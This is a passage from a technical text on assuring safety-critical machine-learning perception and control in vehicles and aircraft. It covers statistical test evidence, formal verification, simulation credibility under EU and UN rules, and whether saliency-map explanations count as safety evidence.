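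A single failure can change the result of the calculation, and the detail in the log then matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Until a failure occurs, whether the log would distinguish these two types makes no difference.

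Suppose the monitor intervenes needlessly once. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, the permissible priors include one under which a good monitor never makes this mistake. Under that prior, the failure rules out a good monitor, so the lowest confidence falls to zero and stays there however many successes follow. An assessor whose log omits the type of failure would instead calculate that a limited number of further successes restores 95% confidence. Incomplete records can therefore make a calculation that is meant to be cautious too optimistic. The zero comes from an extreme prior, which the assessor can exclude by setting a justified minimum rate for each type of failure.

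### Wrong labels and leaked images

All of these methods assume that somebody knows the right answer for each test. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of images and 1% of the labels are wrong. In 10,000 images, testers will see roughly 100 apparent failures caused by bad labels and 10 real ones. They can recheck these disagreements by hand, but that will not reveal cases where the label and the detector are wrong in the same way.

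Errors shared by the test labels and the detector are a particular danger with automatic labelling, which developers use to reduce the cost of large data sets. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the labelling models make unpredictable errors and that human review is slow. If the labelling model and the detector both miss people in dark clothing, the test will count those misses as correct. To find such errors, people need to check a random sample of the images where the two agree, with extra checks for groups that matter to safety.

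Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, which makes the test score too high. A common cause is splitting a video's frames at random, so that one frame goes into the training set and an almost identical one goes into the test set. Comparing compact fingerprints of the images can expose these near-copies. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research that tried this on two driving data sets, KITTI and Cirrus.

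Leakage can also happen without any similar frames. In nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used data sets, the training and test data often cover the same places. A model that draws a map of the road from camera images can do well by memorizing the street. When researchers separated the data by location, performance fell significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best became doubtful. A team that claims its car can handle new streets should therefore keep whole districts out of the training data.

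### Rare events

A representative test can miss a rare danger. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters, the delivery robot meets someone lying on the pavement after a fall. A random sample of 3,000 encounters has a 74% chance of including no one in that position. A detector that misses everyone on the ground could therefore easily pass a test of the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The claim would even be true, since these misses add only 1 in 10,000 to the rate, but the robot would be dangerous to people who cannot move out of its way.

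The safety case needs a separate requirement for detecting people who have fallen. To claim that the detector misses fewer than one in twenty of them, the team needs 59 independent examples without a miss. Waiting for that many to occur naturally would take about 590,000 encounters. Staging falls or generating images of them is much quicker, but the team must then show that the results apply to real people on pavements.

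## What can a formal proof about a neural network add to the argument?

A formal proof can show that a chosen property holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has collected, whereas each test checks a single input. The proof tool treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and searches for an input that breaks the property. If the tool can rule out every such input, the property holds throughout the region.

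### Three kinds of property

Local robustness means that small changes to one particular input cause only small changes in the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it in this way for a network f and an input x₀:

for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

Here x₀ might be a photograph of a pedestrian, ε the largest permitted change to its pixels and δ the largest permitted change in the output. For a classifier, the usual requirement is that the label stays the same.

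An input-output rule applies to a whole region of inputs, which need not lie close to any example:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

A formal rule for a neural network requires the output to meet condition Q whenever the input meets condition P. For example, a collision-avoidance network might be required never to report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

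Closed-loop safety concerns the whole running cycle. The camera c turns the current state s into an image, the network f estimates the state from that image, the controller g chooses an action, and the dynamics d determine the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = d(sₜ, g(f(c(sₜ))))

The third kind of property is that the system reaches no error state, such as a collision, within N steps. Light and weather make camera images vary unpredictably, so analysts often calculate the probability of reaching an error state instead. Only this kind of property describes what the system does, and it is the hardest to prove.

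### Two claims that must accompany a proof

In the AMLAS verification pattern, a proof supports only the claim that the property holds for the formal model. Two further claims connect the proof to the safety requirement. The first is that the property captures what the requirement means in the operating environment, and the second is that the formal model adequately represents the network and its surroundings.

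Suppose a tool proves that no pixel change below 1% alters the delivery robot's answer on any test photograph. The robot must also detect people in winter coats, but the proven property does not cover this requirement because a coat changes the pixels by far more than 1%. The formal model also may not match the network on the robot, for example if the team later compressed the network to fit the robot's computer.

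Paterson and colleagues represent the claim about the requirement's meaning as a justification, which in GSN is a statement of reasons with no evidence beneath it. A reviewer should still ask for evidence, because this claim is often the weakest step in the argument.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty they call the embedding gap. A network receives only numbers, so engineers might encode a switch as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". To save time, they commonly let the proof tool consider every value from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. The tool may then report a failure that could never occur.

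### Fog on a traffic sign

The AMLAS stop-sign example uses the DeepCert tool to find out how much fog the detector can tolerate. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, tried the tool on networks that read speed-limit signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. It creates fog by mixing each pixel with a fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At fog level ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour. The proof uses the solver Marabou to search for a fog level between 0 and a chosen limit at which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If no such level exists, the network classifies that sign correctly at every fog level up to the limit.

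The guarantee applies only to that image. Paterson, Wu and colleagues calculated bounds for 30 images of one type of sign. In the six cases they list for one network, the fog level at which it first failed ranged from 0.45 to 0.83, so these bounds are a poor guide to how it would handle another sign. In an argument about signs in general, the bounds count as 30 unusually thorough tests. Even if the network had tolerated the worst expected fog on all 30 images, and the images were a random sample, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. The sample also favoured the network, because it contained only signs that the network read correctly in clear air.

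Proofs can still catch failures that tests miss. For all 30 speed-limit signs, the proof and a simple search gave the same bound. But on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the search put the first failure at a fog level of 0.365, while the verifier Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network was wrong in thin fog, right at 0.18 and wrong again in thicker fog. The search halves its interval at each step, so it tried 0.5 and then 0.25. Because the network was right at 0.25, the search never tried thinner fog.

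The fog level must also correspond to real fog on the road. DeepCert fogs the whole image evenly, whereas real fog hides distant objects more. In the standard model of fog, light from an object fades exponentially with distance. For a sign 80 metres away, the illustrative limit of 0.5 in the stop-sign example would correspond to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is ordinary fog. Once the team had checked this calculation against photographs taken in fog of known visibility, it could help to show that the formal model represents the car's surroundings.

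Most robustness proofs are less relevant to real driving because they limit the size of pixel changes and do not model weather. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, contrasts these artificial limits with practical disturbances such as rain and fog. In DeepCert's results for one sign, two networks tolerated the same small pixel changes, but one withstood twice as much fog as the other.

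The proofs also covered only small networks, and the two that classified speed-limit signs were correct about 82% and 85% of the time in clear air. Paterson, Wu and colleagues tested the convolutional networks, which reached 98%, but did not prove anything about them.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is much better suited to formal proof. Its lookup tables are too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers have compressed them into small neural networks. Each network takes five measurements of distance, angle and speed and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right.

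Each input has a physical meaning, so engineers can write a rule as ranges of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine such rules, called properties, from the engineers who designed the system. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

This rule is easy to state and check, but it is weak. A network that advised a strong left turn in every encounter would satisfy it and could still steer into other aircraft. Checking rules like this can expose particular mistakes, but it doesn't show that the advice is right everywhere.

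### Checking every point in the table

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center go further, using two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. They treat each lookup table as the specification, run the trained networks on every point of the table's grid, and store the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. In use, the software checks this stored list first and runs the network only if the input is not on it.

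| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored list | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Size of a plain table, at one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. The paper compares the system's size with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, but the grids here are much smaller. For either system, as the last row shows, a plain table of advisories would take less space than the Safety Net and would not need an argument about a neural network. The researchers estimate that a more compact list would cut VCAS to about 20 MiB. The full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion points in each part of its table. A network might save space there, but nobody has yet built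 a Safety Net of that size.

The paper links the method to eleven objectives in EASA's guidance on learning assurance. Four of them show what the full check contributes and what it leaves open:

| EASA objective | Evidence from the check | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04: bound the errors on new inputs | No errors at any grid point | What happens between grid points? |
| LM-10: verify the trained model against its requirements | A comparison with the table at every point | Does the table itself give safe advice? |
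| LM-13: verify robustness in adverse conditions | All extreme cases in the grid; range checks for inputs outside it | What if a faulty sensor gives a wrong value within the range? |
| IMP-11: verify the installed model against its requirements | The same comparison for the installed version | Does the aircraft's computer give the same answers? |

The evidence for LM-04 is valuable because statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A June 2026 draft revision of EASA's guidance splits LM-04 into a bound set in advance and a bound verified afterwards. The paper claims Safety Nets meet the second but offers no solution for the first.

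In flight, measurements rarely fall on a grid point, so the software rounds them to the nearest one. The HCAS grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. If the other aircraft is 5,000 feet away, that can shift its assumed position by up to about 390 feet. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so they may give different advice from the Safety Net. The full check does not show how often this happens or whether the difference is dangerous.

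An earlier study covered the space between points by proving agreement over whole boxes of inputs. This took 304,000 boxes, even with the speeds of both aircraft and the time to closest approach held fixed.

Neither approach would work for a camera. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images, and no table gives the right answer for each.

### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

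TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the whole loop by replacing the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They divided position into five zones and heading into three, and counted how often the network was right or wrong on 11,108 labelled images:

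probability of an estimate in a given state = images from that state with that estimate ÷ all images from that state

For example, the network was right on 67.5% of the images in which the aircraft was heading straight (4,748 of 7,035). The team combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The program PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

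Păsăreanu and colleagues graph their results and print the full model, from which readers can calculate the figures. An aircraft that starts straight on the centre line has about a 1% chance of turning too far within two control steps. Within ten steps, it has about a 10% chance of turning too far and a further 8% chance of leaving the taxiway. A runtime guard rejects images on which the network's internal values suggest an error, and the camera then takes another picture. The guard cuts each of the ten-step chances to about 4.5%.

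These probabilities are far too high for an aircraft in service, partly because the model is coarse. It has only three headings, so two right turns in a row count as an error. The analysis is more useful for finding the cause of the errors. The network mistook a right heading for a left one in 211 of 1,972 images. When this happens, the controller turns the aircraft further right, which causes most of the excessive turns in the printed model.

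Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. They also model mistakes at successive steps as independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for SMIRK's camera frames. Independence is also doubtful for the guard, which rejects 17.9% of images. The system aborts after ten rejections in a row, which would happen about once in 30 million attempts if rejections were independent, but persistent glare could cause all ten.

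Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A single table for both would be too pessimistic in sunshine and too optimistic at dusk. They therefore build a separate table for each condition and link the results:

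chance of an error over two periods = chance of an error in the first + chance of an error in the second after getting through the first

The calculation also accounts for where the aircraft is when the light changes. This removes one misleading average, but an expert still has to list the conditions and collect representative images for each.

### From real numbers to running code

Most proof tools treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

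SoftSign(x) = x ÷ (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, the result never falls as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. An error this small can change the answer when two labels have almost equal scores. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs for which the running code broke a property proved in exact arithmetic.

The order of operations matters too, because rounding can make a + (b + c) differ from (a + b) + c. Graphics processors may set this order as they run. The Safety Net timings come from a desktop workstation, so a developer would have to repeat the full check on the aircraft's computer. Otherwise, the two machines might give different outputs at a point not on the stored list.

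A team could prove the property for the code itself, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. A more practical option is to prove that the right label's score exceeds every other label's by more than any possible rounding error. Networks that use whole numbers also avoid some of these problems, but they need different proof methods.

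A proof tool may itself contain mistakes. One such tool, Marabou, can record its proof steps for a separate, simpler program to check, so the safety case does not have to rely on the whole tool.

Network size also limits what can be proved. For common networks the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Citing the annual competition for verification tools, Manino and colleagues report that the best can prove local robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million is still a challenge. A road-scene detector whose first layer produces 32 maps of 320 by 320 values has over three million neurons in that layer alone.

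## When can simulation and synthetic data be believed?

Road-scene detectors are too large for current proof tools, and real tests of rare dangers are slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe. Safety cases for cars and robots therefore rely heavily on simulation. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a track test of a self-driving car with a pedestrian dummy. Eight people spent half a day setting it up and another half day on about 25 runs, whereas their simulator had produced 1,294 versions of the same encounter. Developers can also repeat simulated tests whenever the software changes.

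A simulator can miss failures that occur in reality, or produce failures that do not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls the first error "false confidence" and the second "false alarms". False confidence is the greater danger in a safety case.

### Each use needs its own claim

| Use of simulation | What the safety case must show |
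|---|---|
| Making training data | The finished model performs well on real verification data |
| Testing a perception model | The model makes the same mistakes on synthetic images as on real ones |
| Replaying logged drives | The new software would have acted almost exactly as the recorded car did |
| Testing the full system | The simulated vehicle fails in the same scenarios as the real one |

Synthetic data needs the least supporting evidence when it is used for training, because tests on real images can expose a model that learned the wrong thing from it. SMIRK had no such check, since its developers both trained and tested it in simulation.

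Synthetic images used as test evidence need to reproduce the detector's failures on real images as well as look realistic. In the stop-sign example, the AMLAS team could photograph 100 signs in real heavy rain and create synthetic versions of the same scenes. Suppose the detector misses ten signs in each set, but only one sign is missed in both. That is the overlap expected by chance. The synthetic images would give the right miss rate without showing which signs are hard to detect, so the team could not rely on them for any other kind of rain or sign.

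Replay has a different limit because it is open-loop, meaning that the system's actions do not affect what it receives next. Suppose the airport shuttle's log shows it braking for a pedestrian at 36 kilometres an hour, and new software would brake half a second later. The shuttle would stop 5 metres farther on, but the recorded images would show the view from its original position, and the recorded pedestrian would be reacting to a shuttle that braked earlier. Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem, but it needs credible models of the sensors, the vehicle and other people's behaviour.

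### What a credibility argument contains

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 (available on EUR-Lex), include a framework for judging simulation. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated parking but did not change the part on simulation.

The framework covers five properties of a simulation: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Suppose the shuttle's makers want to use simulation to test whether the shuttle stops for pedestrians in fog.

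The first step is to define the simulation's scope, such as fog with visibility between 50 and 200 metres, and to justify its assumptions, such as that the fog is equally thick everywhere. A simulated result for visibility of 40 metres would be outside the scope and could not count as evidence.

They then validate the simulator against physical runs. They might compare how far away the shuttle detects a dummy, when it brakes and where it stops. The regulation requires them to justify how closely the two sets of results must agree but gives no numbers, so they have to choose a tolerance and defend it in the safety case.

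Sensitivity analysis identifies the parameters that most affect the simulation's results. If wet-road braking is 2.2 metres per second squared instead of 2.5, the shuttle needs almost 3 metres more to stop from top speed. The makers should measure braking carefully and express the remaining uncertainty as a range. They must carry all such uncertainties through to the final result and add a safety margin where needed. If the real shuttle stopped up to 2 metres beyond the simulated position in the validation runs, a simulated stop 1 metre short of a pedestrian should not count as a pass.

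The makers must also check the simulator's code and estimate its numerical errors. They have to keep every version of the toolchain that produced approval data, trace each result to the version that produced it, and be able to repeat exactly any simulation that involves randomness. They document all this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which must assess the documents and may run its own physical tests.

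One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. No manufacturer can fully demonstrate this. Tests in fog and rain can make it plausible for drizzle, but they provide little evidence about how the toolchain performs in low sun.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) objects that the EU's framework and four others assess single models, while a real toolchain links many. The criticism is partly right. The EU text requires manufacturers to carry uncertainty through the whole toolchain, but validation of the integrated system is only one of four options it lists, and a manufacturer may choose another. The shuttle's makers could validate the fog, camera and brake models separately without finding out that the camera model, which they checked only in clear air, produces too little noise in fog. A reviewer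 should insist on validation of the complete toolchain.

### The United Nations rules

*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that three older UN regulations already accept virtual tests if the developer validates the results against physical tests at the same facility. The paper describes a facility that links a real vehicle to a simulated world. Its developers were still working on a numerical measure of how well the simulation matches reality, which shows that the condition can be hard to meet.

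In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems. It requires manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A late change to a companion global regulation requires them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

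These rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass marks, so they leave much to the assessor's judgement. A workshop in May 2026 discussed extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the matters that still needed agreement.

### From the simulator to the track

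Fremont and colleagues compared simulated and real outcomes. Their car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system whose neural networks find obstacles in laser scans. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The team built a detailed virtual copy of the test site and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

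About 2% of the simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar to other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, because more than half of the runs it marked as dangerous were dangerous in reality. It is harder to say what share of all real failures it would find. Five of the six unsafe track runs came from cases that had failed in simulation, but the team had deliberately tested many more of those cases than would occur in a random sample. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, the calculation would be:

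real failures among cases unsafe in simulation = 2% × 5/8 ≈ 1.3% of all cases

real failures among cases safe in simulation = 98% × 1/15 ≈ 6.5% of all cases

share of real failures that simulation finds = 1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 6.5) ≈ 16%

The true share is probably higher, since the team chose most of the safe cases for their similarity to unsafe ones. The 6.5% also depends on a single failure. But the data do not support "five out of six" either. To measure how many failures a simulator misses, a team needs to run track tests on a random sample of the cases that passed in simulation.

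The missed failure also shows that a large safety margin in simulation can be misleading. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 metres in one of three runs. The case's similarity to unsafe cases was a better sign of danger than its simulated distance.

Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated four of the track runs, using the pedestrian timings measured on the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths of the car differed by 5 to 11 on average, on a scale that counts a metre and a second as equal. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. Even running the same simulation five times gave different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

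Only the collision resulted from a perception failure, in which Apollo lost the pedestrian for at least a second. The team blamed planning for four of the other unsafe runs and a wrong prediction for one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a neural network's perception errors carry over from simulation to reality.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that some failures of a small-scale physical car's neural network appeared only in the real world, where changing light and mechanical delays are hard to simulate. As a low-effort way to choose physical tests, the study suggests starting with the scenarios that the network passed in simulation but was most uncertain about.

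Broader evidence is limited. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted measurements into four kinds: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one kind, and three used all four. A study that measures only image quality cannot show whether a flaw in the images would change a test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for data sets of paired simulated and physical tests that report both kinds of disagreement.

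### When one learned model vouches for another

Conventional simulators draw scenes from hand-built models. Learned simulators use neural networks trained on recorded driving, either to rebuild a recorded scene so that a virtual camera can move through it or to generate new video. Wayve introduced the video generator GAIA-2 in 2025, and Waymo introduced its World Model in 2026. Learned simulators suit end-to-end driving systems, which use a single model for everything from perception to decisions, because these systems need complete sensor data, not just a list of nearby objects. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the issues specific to end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

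Realistic video can be misleading evidence. Suppose a company trains both a delivery robot's detector and a video generator on recordings that include hardly anyone on crutches. When testers ask for a person on crutches, the generator may produce an ordinary walker with two faint sticks. The detector then passes the test by recognising the walker. If the company checks realism with another network trained on similar recordings, that network may also rate the image as realistic. All three models have the same gap in their training data, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an image is still synthetic even if a model learned its appearance from real data.

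Generated video is also harder to label accurately. A conventional simulator stores the exact position of every object, but a video generator may place a pedestrian 2 metres from where the testers asked. Testers could label the video with another detector, but as with other automatic labels, that detector may make the same errors as the system being tested.

Parts of the EU framework are hard to apply here. Engineers can handle version control by storing the generator's weights and random seed. But reviewing the code reveals little about the pictures, and there may be no single number for fog or friction to vary in a sensitivity analysis. The argument therefore has to rely more on validation against reality. The company could stage 60 encounters with people on crutches, keep the recordings out of the generator's training data, generate the same encounters and compare the results one by one.

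Rebuilt scenes are easier to check because testers can compare them with the original recording. This check is weaker when the simulated vehicle leaves the recorded path. If the vehicle swerves behind a parked van that the original camera passed only on the near side, the network has to generate the area behind the van, and testers have no recording of that area to compare it with.

A second simulator helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that simulators can agree with each other without agreeing with physical tests.

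### Replaying human crashes

Developers can also reconstruct a real crash in simulation, replace the human driver with the automated system and see whether it avoids the collision. This tests the system on events known to be dangerous, but crash records rarely contain every detail that matters.

Suppose a car was travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian stepped out, between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds before the car would have reached them. The automated system starts braking after 0.2 seconds, at 6 metres per second squared, and needs about 19 metres to stop. With 1.5 seconds of warning it has nearly 21 metres and avoids the pedestrian, but with 1.2 seconds it has less than 17 metres and hits them at about 18 kilometres an hour. A single reconstruction could give either result, so the developers should simulate the whole range and report how often the system avoids the collision.

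It is also uncertain how the other people in the crash would have responded to the automated car. If it had slowed earlier, the pedestrian might have waited, or the driver behind might have hit the car. A set of human crashes, like the US catalogue of pre-crash situations, leaves out collisions that only an automated car would cause.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose the shuttle's simulator reproduces 90% of real failures and also reports a failure in one of every 1,000 encounters that would really be safe. If p is the shuttle's real failure rate, the chance that a simulated encounter ends in failure is:

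0.9p + 0.001(1 − p)

The team simulates 3,000 independent encounters, chosen to match real use. Even a perfect shuttle would produce three false alarms on average, with only a 5% chance of none. A report of no failures therefore probably means that engineers dismissed some alarms, and the safety case should give the reason for each dismissal. A single safe run on the track is a weak reason, because one of the unsafe cases in the Fremont experiment was safe in two of its four track runs.

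If all the alarms were false, the 3/p rule for tests without a failure gives 95% confidence that 0.9p is below 1 in 1,000. The real failure rate, p, is then below about 1 in 900, so missing a tenth of failures at random raises the limit only slightly. But the 90% is itself an estimate. If it came from reproducing 18 of 20 known failures, the true figure could be as low as 72%, which would raise the limit to about 1 in 720.

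This calculation assumes that the simulator has the same chance of reproducing every failure. In practice it may miss whole types, such as those caused by low sun if it doesn't model glare. Fixing faults then makes the problem worse. Suppose the shuttle fails in ten of every 1,000 real encounters and the simulator reproduces nine of the ten. After the developers fix those nine, the simulator can reproduce none of the failures that remain. The team could now simulate a million encounters without a real failure and calculate a rate below 1 in 300,000, although the true rate is 1 in 1,000. To avoid this error, the team has to measure the simulator again after the fixes, using failures of the current version of the shuttle found on the track or in service.

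## Do explanations of a model count as safety evidence?

Developers use tests, proofs and simulations to examine what a model does, and explanation methods to find out why, for example which part of a camera image led a detector to report a person. The reasons matter because a model can give right answers for bad reasons. If most of the people in the airport shuttle's training images are ground staff in high-visibility jackets, the detector may learn to rely on the jackets, and a test set with the same mix of people would hardly reveal the problem.

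ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data. Developers can even make this analysis a pass/fail criterion, according to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024).

### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example for the shuttle | Claim it could support |
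|---|---|---|
| Saliency map: a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output | The map is brightest over the person | The detector relies on relevant features |
| Counterfactual: a change to the input that would change the output | The shuttle would have braked if the person's coat had been lighter | Investigators can find the cause of an accident |
| Concept-based analysis: a measure of how much the model uses an idea that people can name | "Wheelchair" has no effect on whether the detector reports a person | The developers understood what "detect any person" requires |
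| Stated reasons: text that a driving model writes along with its planned path | "Slowing for a pedestrian on the crossing" | A remote operator can tell when to step in |

Counterfactuals are the easiest of these to check. An investigator can take the stored image, lighten the coat, run the same version of the detector and see whether it now reports the person. The edited image must look realistic, and a lighter coat may be only one of several changes that would have led the detector to report the person. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) treat a product's trustworthiness as having two parts, certification before release and investigations such as this one.

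### The argument for using them

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, argue that explanations can partly make up for the missing specification, because they let experts compare what a model has learned with what they know. Their example is a system that advises doctors when to take a patient off a ventilator. A doctor would expect breathing rate and blood oxygen to matter. If the explanations showed that the advice depended heavily on the time of day, the doctor would suspect that the model had learned the hospital's shift pattern. Test data from the same hospital would contain the same pattern, so a good test score would not rule this out.

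Jia and colleagues use explanations as evidence in a GSN safety argument, with supporting claims that the explanation method is a reasonable choice. They conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. The claims about the method need the most scrutiny, because all the expert's conclusions depend on them.

### Does the map depend on the model?

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the parts of the input that substantially influence the output, and no others. People tend to trust a heat map that highlights the parts they would look at themselves, but an unfaithful map can also highlight those parts.

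Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change when those weights are replaced. The second compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, with maps from a network trained on the correct labels.

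Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same map whatever the model's weights. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed with the weights. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, its signed values no longer correlated with the original, but the map still showed the outline of a bird, so someone judging by eye could have accepted it.

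Later work made the earlier results for individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results depend on the test images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three detectors. EfficientDet-D0 got the top score of 7 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 1 with both versions of guided backpropagation. Results also varied by object class. A safety case therefore cannot rely on a method's good results on a different network.

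Test results from 2025 and 2026 are just as mixed. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the classifier's built-in maps changed strongly when researchers randomised its weights. So did the Grad-CAM++ maps of hand signs in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026). But the SplitLRP method in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) ranked the pixels almost the same way after researchers randomised the last three layers.

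Whether an explanation method passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from a fully randomised network had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure. The method seems to pass by another measure, because the tenth of the image ranked most important overlapped between the two sets of maps by only 10.9%, about what chance would give.

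A method can also pass both of the 2018 tests without giving its users any useful information, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

### From a heat map to "the detector relies on the pedestrian"

Suppose the shuttle's makers produce heat maps for 60 images. Every map is brightest over the pedestrian, and they conclude that the detector relies on the pedestrian. This inference needs five premises, and each has at least one defeater:

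| Premise | Defeater | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The map depends on the trained weights | The method outlines anything with sharp edges | Randomise this detector's weights and compare the maps |
| The bright pixels drive the output | Covering them barely lowers the detection score | Cover pixels in order of brightness, then in random order |
| Nothing else matters as much | The detector also needs the painted crossing | Photograph the same person on plain tarmac |
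| Within the bright area, the detector uses the person | It uses the jacket | Photograph the same people with and without jackets |
| The images represent real use | They leave out the people whom the detector missed | Test those people separately |

A deletion test checks the second premise. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied one to a YOLO detector on two sets of street video, PIE and JAAD. The explanation method, D-RISE, covers parts of the image with 2,000 random masks and records how strongly the detector still responds to the pedestrian. The test then blacks out pixels, starting with those that D-RISE ranks highest, and averages the detector's remaining response. If the ranking is faithful, the average should be low.

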